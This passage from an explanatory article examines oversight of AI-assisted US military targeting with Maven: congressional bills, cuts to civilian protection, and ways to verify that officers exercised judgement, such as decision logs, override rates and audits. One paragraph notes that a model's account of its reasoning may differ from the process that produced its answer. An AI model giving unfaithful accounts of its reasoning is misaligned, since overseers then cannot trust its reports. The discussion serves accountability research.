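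The Pentagon has expanded its use of AI faster than it has strengthened oversight. In his AI strategy of January 2026, Hegseth told the department to remove barriers to adoption and treated moving too slowly as a greater risk than imperfect alignment, meaning systems that don't do quite what their users intend. In March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out in a memo to make Maven a programme of record. That status secures management and a lasting place in the budget for the software, but it is not evidence that people judge targets better with it.

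Meanwhile, the Pentagon was cutting the staff who might have checked targeting decisions. In 2022 Congress ordered it to set up a centre for civilian protection, whose specialists were to work inside targeting teams. By the time of the Minab strike, the Pentagon had cut the civilian-protection mission by about 90 percent, according to Salon's *Hegseth “defunded, impeded” efforts to protect civilians, lawmakers say* (2026). In May 2026 the department's inspector general described civilian-protection efforts as largely "inactive". Ten Democratic lawmakers then sent Hegseth 20 questions, including one about why the department had not cooperated with the inspector general's inquiry.

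Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. An officer's click on an approval button doesn't prove that the officer assessed the decision. The witnesses apparently spoke at a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body that can draw attention to a problem but can't write legislation. They came from two human rights groups, two policy institutes and a university. No serving Pentagon official was on the witness list, so their criticism wasn't tested against the department's account.

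A week later, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that the Pentagon had put AI adoption ahead of governance and that this may have led to faulty AI-assisted operations, according to *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations* (Briseño, 2026). In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) was still setting out what lawmakers should ask officials about AI targeting and the protection of civilians.

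### The bills before Congress

Congress could turn some of these concerns into law through the annual defence authorisation bill. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares the proposals. The Senate's version requires "ultimate human responsibility" for autonomous weapons and for AI used in targeting. A commander or operator must be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the system's use of force, ensure it complies with the law, and understand the context. The bill also requires training in questioning and overriding the system's outputs, and a central record of its failures.

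The House version addresses the gap in Directive 3000.09 more directly. It orders an update to the directive to cover systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, including rules on audits, testing and training. The update would almost certainly cover Maven. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that members of both parties introduced a separate House bill in July that would ensure humans make the final decision when the military uses lethal force.

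A final human decision is the easiest of these requirements to meet, because Maven already includes one. None of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs. They also contain little about the earlier steps, where software may nominate a target or interpret someone's pattern of life before any officer considers a strike.

The outcome was still uncertain in mid-November because both chambers had yet to agree on a joint text and Democrats were about to take control of Congress, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

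### How could anyone prove that an officer exercised judgement?

Nobody can observe judgement directly, so each proposal relies on indirect evidence or on a rule about who may decide.

| Proposal | What it could detect | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision logs | Waived warnings, files open for only seconds, evidence added after approval | Whether the officer thought about the evidence |
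| Override rates | Reviewers who reject far fewer targets than the software gets wrong | Reviewers who reject the wrong targets |
| Testing the person and system together | Mistakes that people make with the software but not without it | The effects of quotas, exhaustion and real danger |
| Independent audit | Bad records, unjustified waivers and mistakes that nobody reported | Anything the armed force withholds or never recorded |
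| Limits on delegation | Software formally making a decision that the rules reserve for a person | A person who copies the software's answer |

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and Senator Adam Schiff's would require systems to distinguish human actions from machine actions. Neither gives much guidance on what to record. The Uruzgan investigation suggests that records should include the communications leading up to a decision. Investigators could trace how "children" became "adolescent" because they had the screeners' chat messages and the crew's radio traffic. A log of only the final approval would have shown an authorised strike on armed men, but not how the wording had changed.

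Logs become less useful if officers know that their superiors judge them by a single logged number. An officer whose commander wants at least five minutes spent on each file can leave a file open while answering email. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also want systems to preserve their written reasoning, which could help investigators find an error. But a model's account of its reasoning may differ from the process that produced its answer, so they ask for reasoning traces that are faithful to that process as well as readable.

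An override rate is the share of a system's proposals that people reject. It means little unless the system's error rate is also known. Suppose an audit finds that 10 of every 100 proposals are mistaken, but reviewers reject only three. They must have approved at least seven mistakes. Ten rejections would not prove careful review either, since reviewers could have rejected sound proposals and approved mistaken ones.

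The measure is most useful for identifying reviewers who never reject anything. If 5 percent of proposals are wrong and a careful reviewer catches half of the mistakes, they should reject about five proposals in 200. The chance that they would reject none is less than 1 percent (0.975²⁰⁰). Armed forces could run this check on their own records, but public figures on override rates are hard to find.

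In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 percent in snow. Those figures describe an old version of the software, and they omit the most important result, which is how accurately analysts identify tanks when using Maven. An analyst working with Maven might have scored above 84 percent if the software found tanks that people overlooked, or below it if the analyst deferred to wrong labels.

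Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would let the defense secretary waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate is no higher than that of trained operators. For decision support, comparing the two error rates would miss how the machine and the human affect each other. Schiff's bill comes closer to measuring this, because it would require tests of how people and machines interact, and tests in realistic settings with civilians present. A good result would still apply only to the people, workload and terrain in the test.

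An independent auditor could draw a random sample of approved targets and have analysts re-examine the original evidence without seeing the software's label or the first decision. This would supply the error rate needed to interpret override figures. It would also catch mistakes that don't look unusual in the logs, such as cases where everyone followed the procedure but the record was wrong. The auditor would need access, and the lawmakers' question about the inspector general suggests that this is hard to get even for an official inside the Pentagon.

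**Limits on delegation.** The ICRC holds that people must make legal determinations, such as whether civilian harm would be excessive. Under such a limit, software could find vehicles and estimate blast damage, but a person would decide whether the target is lawful and the harm acceptable. The limit is harder to apply to tasks that look like data analysis but largely determine whether an attack would be lawful, such as inferring from phone records that a man is a fighter. It also needs one of the other measures to enforce it, because an officer can sign a determination that simply repeats the software's.

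### Secrecy and speed

Armed forces have good reasons to keep some of this evidence secret. A log can reveal which phones an intelligence agency intercepts, and an enemy could use a published error rate for snow to decide when to move its tanks. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would therefore let the Pentagon delay notice to Congress about certain AI uses when immediate disclosure could endanger national security.

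This is an argument against publication more than against audit, since inspectors with security clearance can read classified logs. But secrecy also hides basic facts that would reveal little to an enemy. The Pentagon's AI chief said under oath in June 2026 that Grok had contributed to Maven workflows during the Iran war, in which forces used more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets within 96 hours. The statement came in a lawsuit against xAI, not in a public report on targeting, and did not make clear what Grok did.

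The objection about speed is that the slower side loses. Good Morning America's *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI* (2026) reports that Hegseth has listed targeting cycles among the areas where AI provides an advantage. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* quotes him as saying, when he announced a new command for autonomous warfare in September, that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He meant drones and robotic systems, but the same reasoning could apply to any extra step before a strike. Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compares the Pentagon's present approach to sprinting with scissors.

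The need for speed is a weak objection to logs, override rates and audits, because software can write a log in the background and an auditor can work after the strike. It is a stronger objection to Rosen and Anderson-Samways's proposal that operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle.

The strength of human review depends on the number of targets and staff. American and Israeli forces struck 17,000 targets in Iran in 40 days, or about 425 a day, according to the monitoring group Airwars. If each target needed three five-minute reviews, a day's targets would take about 106 hours, or 13 people on eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 31 people, more than the 18th Airborne Corps had in the cell it used in its Maven exercises.
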